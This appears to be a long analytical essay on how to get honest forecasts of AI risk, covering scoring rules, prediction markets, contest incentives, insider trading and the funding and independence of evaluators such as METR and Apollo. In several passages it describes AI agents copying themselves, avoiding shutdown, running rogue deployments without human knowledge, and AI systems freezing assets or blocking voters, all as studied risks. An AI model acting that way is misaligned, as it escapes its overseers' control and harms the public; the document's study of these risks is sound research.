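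Weaver and Prelec tested the truth serum by asking people which names and terms they recognised from a list that was one-third invented. People paid according to their truth serum scores claimed to recognise fewer invented items, even when the experimenters also offered them 10 cents for every item they said they recognised. However, the experimenters had told them that honesty would raise their scores, and Lehmann argues that most such studies test the effect of this assurance rather than the scoring formula. In one experiment without the assurance, participants who saw their scores claimed fewer invented items as they went along, which is some evidence that the formula itself works. Lehmann still considers the evidence too weak to recommend any of these mechanisms for science, policy or business.

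The method could be useful if, as Coxon claims, senior staff at AI companies express more fear in private than in public. But the payment would have to outweigh whatever they might lose by speaking honestly. Even if the method worked perfectly, it would only reveal what the experts believe, which may be wrong.

### Self-resolving prediction markets

An ordinary prediction market pays traders once the outcome is known. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe one that pays them according to its own last forecast:

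1. Participants arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and adds her own.
2. After each forecast, the market ends with a fixed probability. If that is 5%, it will last for 20 forecasts on average.
3. The last few participants receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else is paid for how much she improved on the forecast before hers, using the final forecast in place of the truth.

If the previous forecast was s, hers is q and the final one is r, her payment is proportional to

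r ln(q / s) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − s)).

Suppose she raises the forecast from 2% to 5%. She earns about 0.026 units if the final forecast is 6%, and loses about 0.012 if it is back at 2%. Someone who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, so a group cannot make money by agreeing to say the same thing. Some older designs lack this protection. Lehmann describes an experiment with one of them in which players quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, while players on fixed pay were more truthful.

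The final forecaster's estimate is used in place of the actual outcome because she has seen everything the others reported and has evidence of her own. People near the end receive a flat fee because they might otherwise profit by misleading her. Earlier forecasters have less to gain from misleading her, because many people will add their own evidence before the market ends.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. They assume that everyone starts from the same prior beliefs, reasons perfectly, and has evidence that is independent of the others' once the true outcome is given. But AI forecasters read many of the same papers and posts. If the first twenty pick up the same mistaken belief from one of these sources, the final forecast will contain that mistake and they will be rewarded for it. A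 project that brought worried and unworried forecasters together for eight weeks showed that they also start from different beliefs.

### Conditional trees

Another approach is to find near-term events that would change people's forecasts of a distant catastrophe. In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. They then named events that would greatly change this probability and had at least a 10% chance of happening. In some cases, that chance assumed that an earlier event on their list had happened. Together, the events form a tree of paths towards or away from extinction.

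The researchers turned the branches into 75 questions with fixed criteria. For example, an expert might fear that institutions will hand so much power to AI systems that people can no longer overrule them. One question that would detect an early form of this is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have done any of several things, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

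The study ranks questions by "value of information", which depends on how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her forecast. For example, a forecaster might give extinction a 1% chance and a warning sign a 20% chance. She would raise her extinction forecast to 3% if the sign appeared and lower it to 0.5% if it did not. Her forecast therefore has a 20% chance of changing by 2 percentage points and an 80% chance of changing by 0.5, for an average change of 0.8 points. A sign that would raise her forecast to 50% but had only a one in 10,000 chance of appearing would change it by about 0.01 points on average.

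The study's own measure is more elaborate and gives each question's value as a percentage of the maximum, which is the value of learning outright whether AI causes extinction. Eight superforecasters supplied the estimates. Some of the highest-rated questions were:

| Subject of the question | Source | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
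| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or free movement | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Success in aligning superhuman AI | Forecasting platforms | 0.28% |
| A long-standing bet on the Turing test | Forecasting platforms | 0.27% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but the factor of nine is very uncertain because there were only eight forecasters. The comparison also favours the interviews, because people on the platforms choose questions for many reasons besides how informative they are about extinction.

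The ratings measure how much forecasters expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they will or should. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030 whether the forecasters update as they predicted. Even if they do, the best question in the table has only about 6% of the value of knowing whether the catastrophe will happen.

### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to find out why. Eleven were worried experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The other eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

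The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the project's arguments were not why they changed their forecasts. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap well.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of participants by only about 1.2 points, or 5%.

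Basic probability explains part of this result. Suppose a sceptic gives catastrophe a 0.12% chance but would raise that to 10% after some warning sign. He can then give the sign at most a 1.2% chance, because 1.2% of 10% is already 0.12%. The worried group might consider the same sign quite likely, and if it appeared, the two sides could move much closer together than either expects on average.

Both the worried group and the sceptics thought AI would very probably outperform people in most economically relevant thinking by 2100. They disagreed about how long AI would take to go far beyond human ability, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of very bad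 outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

The worried group also put more trust in arguments with many steps. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that this was because predicting a break with history takes a longer argument than predicting continuity. Another replied that this was probably the explanation, but that relying on a long argument was still a serious weakness, since such arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people with good forecasting records. A third pointed out that the worried group had itself described survival as the outcome that requires many things to go right. The two sides therefore disagree about which outcome is the default, and no forecasting question that resolves by 2030 is likely to settle that.

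### Step-by-step risk models

Engineers often estimate the risk of disasters that have never happened by breaking each disaster into smaller events. In 1975, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did this for reactor accidents. Researchers now build similar models for AI. For a cyberattack, they estimate how many attackers there are, how often each attacks, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. They then ask experts how AI would change each number.

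*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems that remain unsolved after a workshop with 22 experts. Some of the experts helped develop the two methods the paper compares, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulties.

Most current models assume that the steps of an attack are independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 30% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds 0.8% of the time. Now suppose the AI is equally likely to be capable, with a 55% chance at each step, or weak, with a 5% chance. The average for each step is still 30%, but the whole attack now succeeds 4.6% of the time, almost six times as often. Estimating how each pair of quantities is related quickly becomes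 impractical, because five quantities have ten pairs and ten quantities have 45.

The models also cover only scenarios that someone has thought of, so many of their totals are best read as lower bounds. Most describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders keep changing their methods.

Researchers can at least test some of the steps in a model of a catastrophe. In Active Site's laboratory trial, for example, far fewer novices with language models completed the tasks than forecasters had expected. Jackson and colleagues recommend using randomised trials like this one to check parts of a model. But even if every step were accurate, researchers would not know whether the model had left out a route to disaster or combined the steps correctly.

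An imperfect model can still help with some decisions. Two models might give very different estimates of the expected damage from AI-assisted attacks and still rank the same safeguard first, and a regulator could use that ranking to choose between safeguards. To decide whether a system is safe enough to release, however, the regulator needs an upper limit on the risk, which a model with missing scenarios cannot provide.

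### The case against using these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on probabilities of AI extinction. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* first appeared in 2024, and they reposted it in October 2026 because they thought the newer estimates were no more rigorous. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways:

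- Past frequencies: nothing similar enough to AI extinction has happened before.
- Deduction from a reliable theory: this helps with asteroid impacts, which are purely physical events, but nobody has such a theory of how AI and society will develop.
- Personal judgement: a sceptic has no reason to accept someone else's guess.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is partly about democracy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, especially when the restriction burdens some people more than others. For example, a ban on releasing powerful AI models for public download would hurt the companies and users who rely on such models. An official who justified the ban with a 10% risk of extinction would have to explain where the 10% came from. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to academics making such forecasts or companies using them.

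The adversarial collaboration supports the view that these probability estimates are unreliable, since two informed groups still differed by a factor of more than 160 after weeks of discussion. But that doesn't mean governments can do without them. A government that decides not to intervene in AI is also judging the risk small enough to accept. Stating a probability at least lets critics see and challenge that judgement.

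Some decisions are also the same across the whole range of estimates. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people by 1% of its current value. If that chance is 0.12%, the safeguard saves 9,600 lives on average, at about $1 million each. If it is 20%, the cost per life is about $6,000. American regulators often value preventing a death at $10 million or more, so the safeguard is worth buying in both cases. If it cost $1 trillion, the cost per life would be $104 million at the lower estimate and $625,000 at the higher one, and the decision would depend on which group is right.

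Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the reduction of one-hundredth is another guess. That objection is a good reason to demand evidence that a safeguard works, but it applies to most policies against rare disasters. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that even modest improvements in forecasts of the next one to five years could save a very large number of lives in expectation. People can also check these forecasts sooner than longer-range ones.

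The probabilities are therefore most useful for choosing precautions that take little money or effort and for deciding what to study next. If a policy is worthwhile only when the risk is close to 20%, the current probabilities cannot justify it on their own. Its supporters need evidence that doesn't depend on whose forecast one believes.

### Self-defeating warnings

A forecast of catastrophe can become inaccurate by persuading people to act. Suppose the actuary thinks a catastrophe has a 10% chance if governments do nothing new and a 2% chance if they require a particular safeguard. She gives them a 60% chance of requiring it, so her overall forecast is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%. If publishing this forecast raises the chance of action to 90%, the risk falls to 2.8%. If no catastrophe follows, critics may call her an alarmist, even though her warning lowered the risk.

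Reassuring forecasts can also become wrong because people act on them. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.12%, and the two groups differed partly over how well they expected society to deal with the danger. If a government did nothing because the sceptics' figure was low, it could weaken the response that helped make the figure low.

A forecaster should state what response she assumes. Karger and colleagues suggest asking for three probabilities: one overall, one if a policy takes effect immediately, and one if it does not. The timing matters because governments often act when things are already going badly. A forecaster might predict more COVID-19 deaths with a mask mandate than without one, even if she thinks masks save lives, because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. A strict AI law might be most likely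 after a serious accident, so a forecast that assumes only that the law will pass at some point could make it look harmful.

Only one of the two conditions will occur, so the forecast for the other can never be scored. But the actuary's estimate of a 60% chance that governments will require the safeguard can be scored if she gives it a deadline.

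## How do prizes, markets and reputation distort forecasts?

Forecasters with no ties to AI developers can still have a reason to publish numbers they don't believe. Contest prizes, bets and reputation may reward them for forecasting more or less risk than their evidence supports.

### Winner-take-all contests

Suppose ten equally informed people each believe that an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the one with the best Brier score wins a prize. If all ten say 70%, they tie, and a random draw gives each a one-in-ten chance of winning. If one of them says 71% instead, she has the best score whenever the event happens, so her chance of winning rises to seven in ten. The exaggeration worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

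Her rivals can exaggerate too, until every answer is either 0% or 100%. Once seven of the ten say 100% and three say 0%, nobody can gain by switching. The seven share a 70% chance of winning and the three share a 30% chance, so each contestant again has a one in ten chance. The average of the ten answers is still 70%, but no single contestant's answer is useful to a reader.

Most forecasters care about accuracy as well as winning. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who want both a good score and a better score than their rival, and found that they typically still exaggerate their probabilities towards 0% or 100%.

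Prizes distort forecasts in real contests. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games. He built one model of the games and another of what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. The organisers got forecasts designed to win, and Landgraf put effort into modelling his rivals that he could have put into predicting the games.

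In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated 10,000 contests with ten yes-or-no questions each. Some skilled forecasters answered honestly. Others, equally skilled, took the question closest to 50% and moved their answer to 0% or 100% at random. Those who changed an answer reached the top five most often, and the honest skilled forecasters did so less often than unskilled forecasters who got lucky.

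Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that adding questions to a contest doesn't always remove this problem, though organisers often assume it does. In their example, one forecaster knows that each event has either a 10% or a 90% chance, while her rivals know nothing and say 50%. She is so far ahead that she can lose only if there is a run of surprises, so she does better by saying 30% instead of 10% and 70% instead of 90%, which makes each surprise hurt her score less. The incentive is tiny, however, because with 32 questions honesty would lose her about one contest in 1,200. They also showed that two rivals will be nearly honest if each has a real chance of winning and is unsure what the other will say.

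AI forecasting contests are more vulnerable than most to distortion by prizes, because one surprise can settle many of their questions. A contestant who cares only about finishing near the top has reason to skew every answer towards fast progress, since they will then finish near the top if progress is fast and near the bottom if it is slow.

### A lottery that rewards honesty

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can make honesty strictly the best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Their solution is to draw the winner by lottery. With n forecasters and one event, each person's chance of the prize is

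1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others),

where a score is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. Nobody can influence the others' scores, so the only way to improve her chance is to improve her own expected score, and she does that by stating her belief. In the ten-person contest, saying 71% would now lower her chance of the prize from 10% to 9.999%, and saying 100% would lower it to 9.1%.

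The disadvantage is that luck mostly decides who wins. With n forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so the best of 100 has at most a 1 in 50 chance. For contests with many independent questions, Witkowski and colleagues propose a separate lottery on each question, with the prize going to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, the best forecaster is almost certain to win, but the number needed can be very large. Suppose one of 100 contestants is certain and right on all 100 questions, and the other 99 are certain and wrong. On average, she wins two lotteries and each of the others wins about one, but the luckiest of the 99 will probably win at least four.

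Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, note that the original analysis of the lottery called for about a million questions to pick a near-best forecaster from 100. They proved that fewer are enough, though the number still grows slightly faster than the number of contestants. They also designed an alternative in which the choice of winner responds only gradually to each forecast, so forecasters may gain by misreporting their beliefs slightly, but not by more than that. Going from 100 contestants to 10,000 roughly doubles the number of questions this method needs, compared with a 200-fold increase for the lottery. Organisers rarely use either method, according to Monroe and colleagues.

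### Faults on forecasting platforms

Sempere and Lawsen also examined the rules of public forecasting sites. Their most serious finding was about Good Judgment Open, which averaged each person's daily Brier scores over the time a question stayed open. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an event happens within two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves No after a year. If the event happens, the question closes and the first two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they count for only two weeks out of 52. A forecaster who says r for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards therefore expects a score of

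0.1 × (1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r².

This is lowest, and therefore best, when r is about 74%, even though she believes the probability is 10%. Many questions about AI harm work the same way, because an accident can resolve them as Yes on any day, but they can resolve as No only at the deadline. On such questions, the rule rewarded forecasters for overstating the risk early.

The company behind the site told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the fault. It had raised it during the US government tournament in which it first identified superforecasters, but other participants voted against changing the rule. Its private platform for superforecasters uses a proper scoring rule. Sempere and Lawsen thought the fault had probably done little damage to the research from that tournament.

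Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* still gives a Brier score relative to the crowd as the site's main measure. Comparing people with the crowd doesn't fix the problem with questions that close early, so anyone who relies on the site's records should check how it now weights those questions. Metaculus does not have this problem. According to its *Scores FAQ*, when a question closes early, forecasters get zero points for each remaining day of its planned period, and those days still count in the average.

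Metaculus has dealt with some of the other faults that Sempere and Lawsen described:

| Fault | Why it paid | Current rule on Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping uncertain questions | Someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 would expect to worsen it on any event with a chance between 10% and 90% | Contest scores are a sum, and a skipped question adds zero |
| Copying the crowd | The crowd's forecast beats most of its members | Many contest questions hide the crowd's forecast at first |
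| Keeping information secret | Rivals could use it to catch up | Scores on each question still sum to zero, so helping a rival still costs points |
| Gambling for a top place | Only the top few won prizes in some contests | Everyone with a positive total shares the prize money, in proportion to the square of the total |

Competition can lead forecasters to share less. In 2021, nine of the ten top-ranked forecasters on Metaculus commented on at most 21% of the questions they answered. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that he or she had come to comment less, especially in contests with cash prizes.

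The squared prize rule, which Metaculus introduced in March 2024, still rewards some gambling. A forecaster who is sure of 10 points has a squared score of 100. An even chance of 20 points or nothing gives her the same average score, but an average squared score of 200. The advantage of gambling shrinks when a contest has many independent questions, because good and bad luck then largely cancel out. Metaculus calls the rule "essentially proper" under that condition, and gives less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others. In a contest entirely about AI progress, most questions may be correlated.

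### Herding and exaggeration

Many people who forecast AI risk never enter a contest. They depend on their reputation, which can shift their forecasts towards the consensus or away from it.

*The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen, 2006) explains the pull towards the consensus. Suppose most experts expect AI-assisted fraud to cost $5 billion next year, but a forecaster's own evidence points to $25 billion. She trusts the two equally, so her honest estimate is $15 billion. If she publishes that, readers who assume she is honest can work out that her evidence pointed to $25 billion. That evidence will probably look poor in hindsight, because she expects the true figure to be about $15 billion. If she publishes $10 billion instead, readers will infer that her evidence pointed to $15 billion, the figure she expects. Once readers realise that forecasters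 do this, they stop taking exact figures at face value, and she can tell them only roughly whether her evidence was high or low.

David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum described the opposite pull in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999). In their model, employers pay economists partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity of being right. An economist who alone is right gets all the publicity, so economists with identical information make different forecasts, like the ten contestants who ended up at 0% and 100%. Laster, Bennett and Geoum then studied 20 years of forecasts of American economic growth. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters stayed far from it year after year. Independent forecasting firms, which had the most to gain from publicity, strayed furthest from the average.

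The pressures to conform and to stand out both plausibly affect AI commentators. A junior researcher whose colleagues all put the risk of catastrophe near 2% has a reason not to publish an estimate of 30%, and the same applies if the numbers are reversed. In both cases, no outcome will soon prove her right. A newsletter writer or podcast guest may gain more from standing out, whether by predicting extinction or by calling the whole subject a fantasy.

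Financial incentives can favor either high or low estimates of AI risk. A charity that raises funds to prevent AI catastrophes could lose donors if it found the danger negligible, and a writer known for debunking AI fears could lose subscribers by taking one of those fears seriously. A shareholder in an AI company benefits if customers think the technology is powerful and legislators think it is safe. Short sellers, who profit when share prices fall, may want the public to believe it is weak and dangerous.

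A forecaster's stake in the answer doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. People often choose their jobs, causes and investments because of what they already believe, so a worried forecaster with worried donors may be sincere. Asking commentators the same question both publicly and anonymously would help show whether they say in public what they believe. If their public answers were consistently more extreme, they would probably be seeking publicity. If their public answers were consistently closer to the consensus, they would probably be herding.

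### Prices as probabilities

Traders in a prediction market lose money when they are wrong, which should discourage exaggeration. In a typical market, a Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens and a No contract pays $1 if it doesn't. If Yes costs 6 cents, someone who thinks the event has a 10% chance will buy it, because she expects 10 cents back on average, and her purchases push the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 3% will buy No, which pushes the price of Yes down. The price settles at a rough average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by how much they bet.

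Traders have much more incentive to correct a market's price on a question about next month than on one about 2050. A trader who pays 94 cents at the end of 2026 for No on a question about 2050 will get $1 after 24 years if she is right, a return of about 0.26% a year. If government bonds pay 4%, the same 94 cents in bonds would grow to $2.41. Even someone certain that the event won't happen would therefore do better with bonds if No costs more than 39 cents. If the question ends in a month, a trader who buys No at 94 cents and is right earns 6.4% in that month.

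If an exchange pays no interest on traders' money, the price of a bet on a distant event can be badly wrong without giving anyone a reason to correct it. Suppose every trader believes that an event has a 6% chance of happening by 2050. At 4% interest, a contract that pays $1 if the event happens (Yes) is worth about 2 cents today, and one that pays $1 if it doesn't (No) is worth about 37 cents. Traders will not buy Yes above 2 cents, and they will not buy No unless the price of Yes rises above 63 cents, so any price in between is compatible with the same belief. The exchange could largely remove this problem by paying traders the market rate of interest on the money it holds for them.

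Interest payments would not fix prediction markets on human extinction. A Yes contract pays out only if extinction happens, and nobody would be alive to collect, so the contract is worthless however likely extinction is.

Two people who disagree could arrange a loan instead. The sceptic lends the worried person $100 now, to be repaid in 2050 if humanity survives. At 4% interest, a sceptic who sees no risk of extinction wants at least $256 back. Someone who gives extinction a 20% chance would agree to repay up to $320, so the two can agree on terms. But the difference between these amounts is less than one percentage point of interest a year. A lender might well charge more than that for the ordinary risk that a stranger doesn't repay after 24 years, so the terms would reveal little about either person's view of extinction.

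Traders can also distort a price by spreading false news. Sempere and Lawsen describe how, in 2017, a supposed polling firm put the singer Kid Rock ahead of Michigan senator Debbie Stabenow. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, and ended the day at 70. Whoever published the poll may mainly have wanted to fool the press, but a trader could try the same thing for profit with an invented leak about an AI model.

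### Insider trading on AI companies

Staff at AI companies know things that outside traders don't, such as when a model will launch. In February 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), relaying WIRED's reporting, says OpenAI did not disclose the employee's name or the trades.

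The financial data firm Unusual Whales looked for other cases in Polymarket's public transaction records. It flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, around events such as the launches of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser in October 2025, 13 new accounts together bet more than $309,000. In an older example, someone opened an account after OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, made over $16,000 by betting on his return, and then stopped using the account.

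These patterns justify suspicion but do not prove insider trading. Anyone who searches thousands of accounts for well-timed bets will find some that were only lucky, as with the 1,000 people guessing at ten questions. Thirteen new accounts betting the same way within hours are harder to explain by luck, though the traders could have seen a public hint or copied each other.

Prediction markets have begun to act against insider trading. Kalshi, an American exchange, reported suspicious trading to the federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission and tightened its own checks. According to Tech Times, one person involved, an employee of the YouTube star MrBeast, received a suspension and a fine of more than $20,000. By June, ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) described the platforms as being in a "race" to curb insider trading. In October, Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argued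 that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). Federal regulators and the states were still in dispute over prediction markets.

Polymarket's transparency let outsiders spot the suspicious bets. But they saw account addresses rather than names, so OpenAI, which knew who had access to its plans, was better placed to identify a culprit.

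Some people defend insider trading because it makes prices more accurate. If an employee knows that a model will launch tomorrow and buys Yes shares until the price rises from 30 to 80 cents, everyone who sees the price learns that a launch is more likely. In principle, an engineer who knew that a developer was hiding a serious safety failure could also reveal it through the market, without speaking to a reporter.

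However, other traders lose the money that insiders win. If they expect to lose, they will leave, and the market will reflect fewer people's knowledge. Insiders may also be able to change the outcome, for instance by delaying a launch they have bet against. And an accurate price can still mislead readers about risk. Suppose there had been a market on whether OpenAI would report a high persuasion score in 2025. An employee who knew the company was about to drop the persuasion category could have driven the price of Yes towards zero. The price would have predicted OpenAI's report correctly, but readers might have concluded that its models were not persuasive.

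Insider trading also makes a market less independent. If the best-informed traders work for the AI developer being assessed, the price depends on what they know and how much of it they will risk their jobs to reveal.

### What a payment rule needs

A sponsor who wants honest forecasts should pay by a proper scoring rule, with enough money to outweigh the forecaster's other interests. Suppose the actuary earns $100 × (1 − Brier score) on each question. If she believes the risk is 15% but says 5%, she loses only $1 on average. Because small lies cost so little, if she gained 20 cents elsewhere for each percentage point she took off her forecast, she would earn the most by lowering it ten points.

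A forecaster's payment should depend on her own score, not on her rank. Witkowski and colleagues note that sponsors like a single large prize because it attracts publicity and is simple to pay. But a sponsor can also cap payments based on individual scores. With 20 forecasters and 300 questions, paying each forecaster up to $100 per question could never cost more than $600,000. Much of that money would reward little skill, because someone who always said 50% would earn $75 a question. The sponsor could pay only for improvement on a baseline fixed in advance, but scores below the baseline must then reduce the payment for scores above it. Otherwise, forecasters would again profit from gambling.

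The contract also has to last long enough for skill to outweigh luck, which means hundreds of questions on varied subjects over several years. If the sponsor rehires only the top scorer each year, the job becomes the prize in another winner-take-all contest. Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying a team for its joint accuracy, so that members gain by sharing what they know. They also suggest keeping winners anonymous to reduce the rewards of fame, but that would prevent strangers from checking a named person's record. Publishing every forecaster's full record, with error margins but no ranking, would allow such checks without creating a first place to gamble for.

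## What do developers still control when outsiders assess them?

Outside forecasters need evidence as well as a fair payment rule that gives them a reason to be honest. Much of the best evidence about AI risk is inside the companies that build the systems, and outsiders have to accept the companies' conditions to see it. Evaluators have negotiated these conditions in the most detail, and forecasters depend on what the evaluators can publish.

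### Who pays the evaluator

METR and Apollo Research both assess AI models in cooperation with developers, but they have opposite policies on payment. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from people who work at the leading ones. It relies mainly on donations from foundations, individuals and pooled charitable funds, and has a small contract to advise the European AI Office. METR argues that independent funding lets it pursue the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate.

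The rule about employees covers money that a ban on company funding would miss. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest such sale ever. Many of its employees may soon be rich, and some of them worry about AI risk. Without the rule, they could end up providing much of METR's budget even if Anthropic gave it nothing.

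Apollo Research asks the organisations it works for to pay the market price. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that it wants evaluation to become an industry like other established ones, in which evaluators earn a fair return. Apollo leaves open whether another arrangement might be better once the field has matured. For now, Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, and it accepts no grants or investments from these organisations outside its contracts. Staff with a financial interest in a company cannot help evaluate it.

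Apollo's approach has practical advantages. Fees can pay for more testing than donors will fund, and they could help an evaluator compete with the salaries that, according to Barnes, make it hard for METR to recruit. But a ban on fees that depend on the result covers only the current contract. Suppose a client pays an evaluator $1 million a year, and a harsh report would raise the chance that the client leaves from 20% to 40%. The report would reduce the evaluator's expected income next year by $200,000, even though no fee depends on the result.

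METR avoids this problem in its funding but has a smaller version of it with the free tokens that developers give it for evaluations, research and engineering. If a developer stopped providing them, METR would have to buy its own or do less work. How much this matters depends on what the tokens are worth compared with METR's budget, and on whether donors would pay for replacements.

In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning an outside body whose staff work inside the company they evaluate. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, although it said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better and that neither existed yet.

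Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has a commercial interest in Anthropic's products as well as in the evaluation contract. Apollo's rules might not forbid this arrangement, because they cover fees, grants, investments and the finances of individual staff, while Accenture's interest comes from being a customer.

### Paying for silence about the payment

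A contract can also stop an outside body from revealing who paid it. Contributors to FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test, learned of OpenAI's funding only when OpenAI announced its o3 model's results in December 2024. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said that its contract with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 launch. He said Epoch AI had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians.

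Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI kept that promise. Epoch AI's other safeguard was a separate set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, on which Epoch AI could test models itself. The separate set is the better protection, because a model that had memorised the answers to the other problems would do much worse on it.

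The secrecy mattered even if OpenAI kept its promise. Mathematicians who would have objected to helping OpenAI had no chance to refuse, and forecasters who used FrontierMath scores could not account for OpenAI's advantage. Epoch AI could have told both groups without publishing any of the problems.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR needs developers to give it access to models that the public cannot use, though it does not need their money. In early 2026 it persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to take part in a joint assessment, which it published in May. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

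Each company gave METR private information about how staff used and monitored AI, as well as access to its most capable internal models, including the reasoning text they write while working. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, the company decided which private facts METR could reveal, and METR then wrote the public report. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop.

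The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes in response to their comments. These terms were an improvement on earlier agreements, but they did not apply to all of METR's work. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The companies could also remove private information, and METR noted this only when it judged the missing information very important to its conclusions. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave the project without anyone announcing that it had taken part.

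If companies can leave an assessment without readers being told, the published results can be biased even when every sentence is true. Suppose half of the companies assessed have a serious problem, and half of those leave after they learn of it. Only a third of the remaining companies will have a serious problem, so the industry will look safer than it is. Readers of the Frontier Risk Report know which four companies stayed, but the terms would have kept them from learning about a fifth company that left.

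METR also said that needing good relations with the companies affected its own choices. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it objected to relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant to the main question, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions. A reader commented under the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

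Few organisations disclose such pressures on themselves, and METR deserves credit for doing so. Still, METR has reasons to present the work favourably. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the Frontier Risk Report as the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far. That may be true, but the description does not mention the silent exit.

### METR's disagreements with Anthropic

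METR depends on developers for access, but it has still criticised Anthropic's case that its systems are safe enough. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claims about the danger that AI will greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing.

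METR needed unpublished material to assess Anthropic's case properly. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public report, an internal review, and some results from Anthropic's monitoring of how much AI was speeding up its research. Outsiders who read METR's verdict could not repeat the review because they lacked this material.

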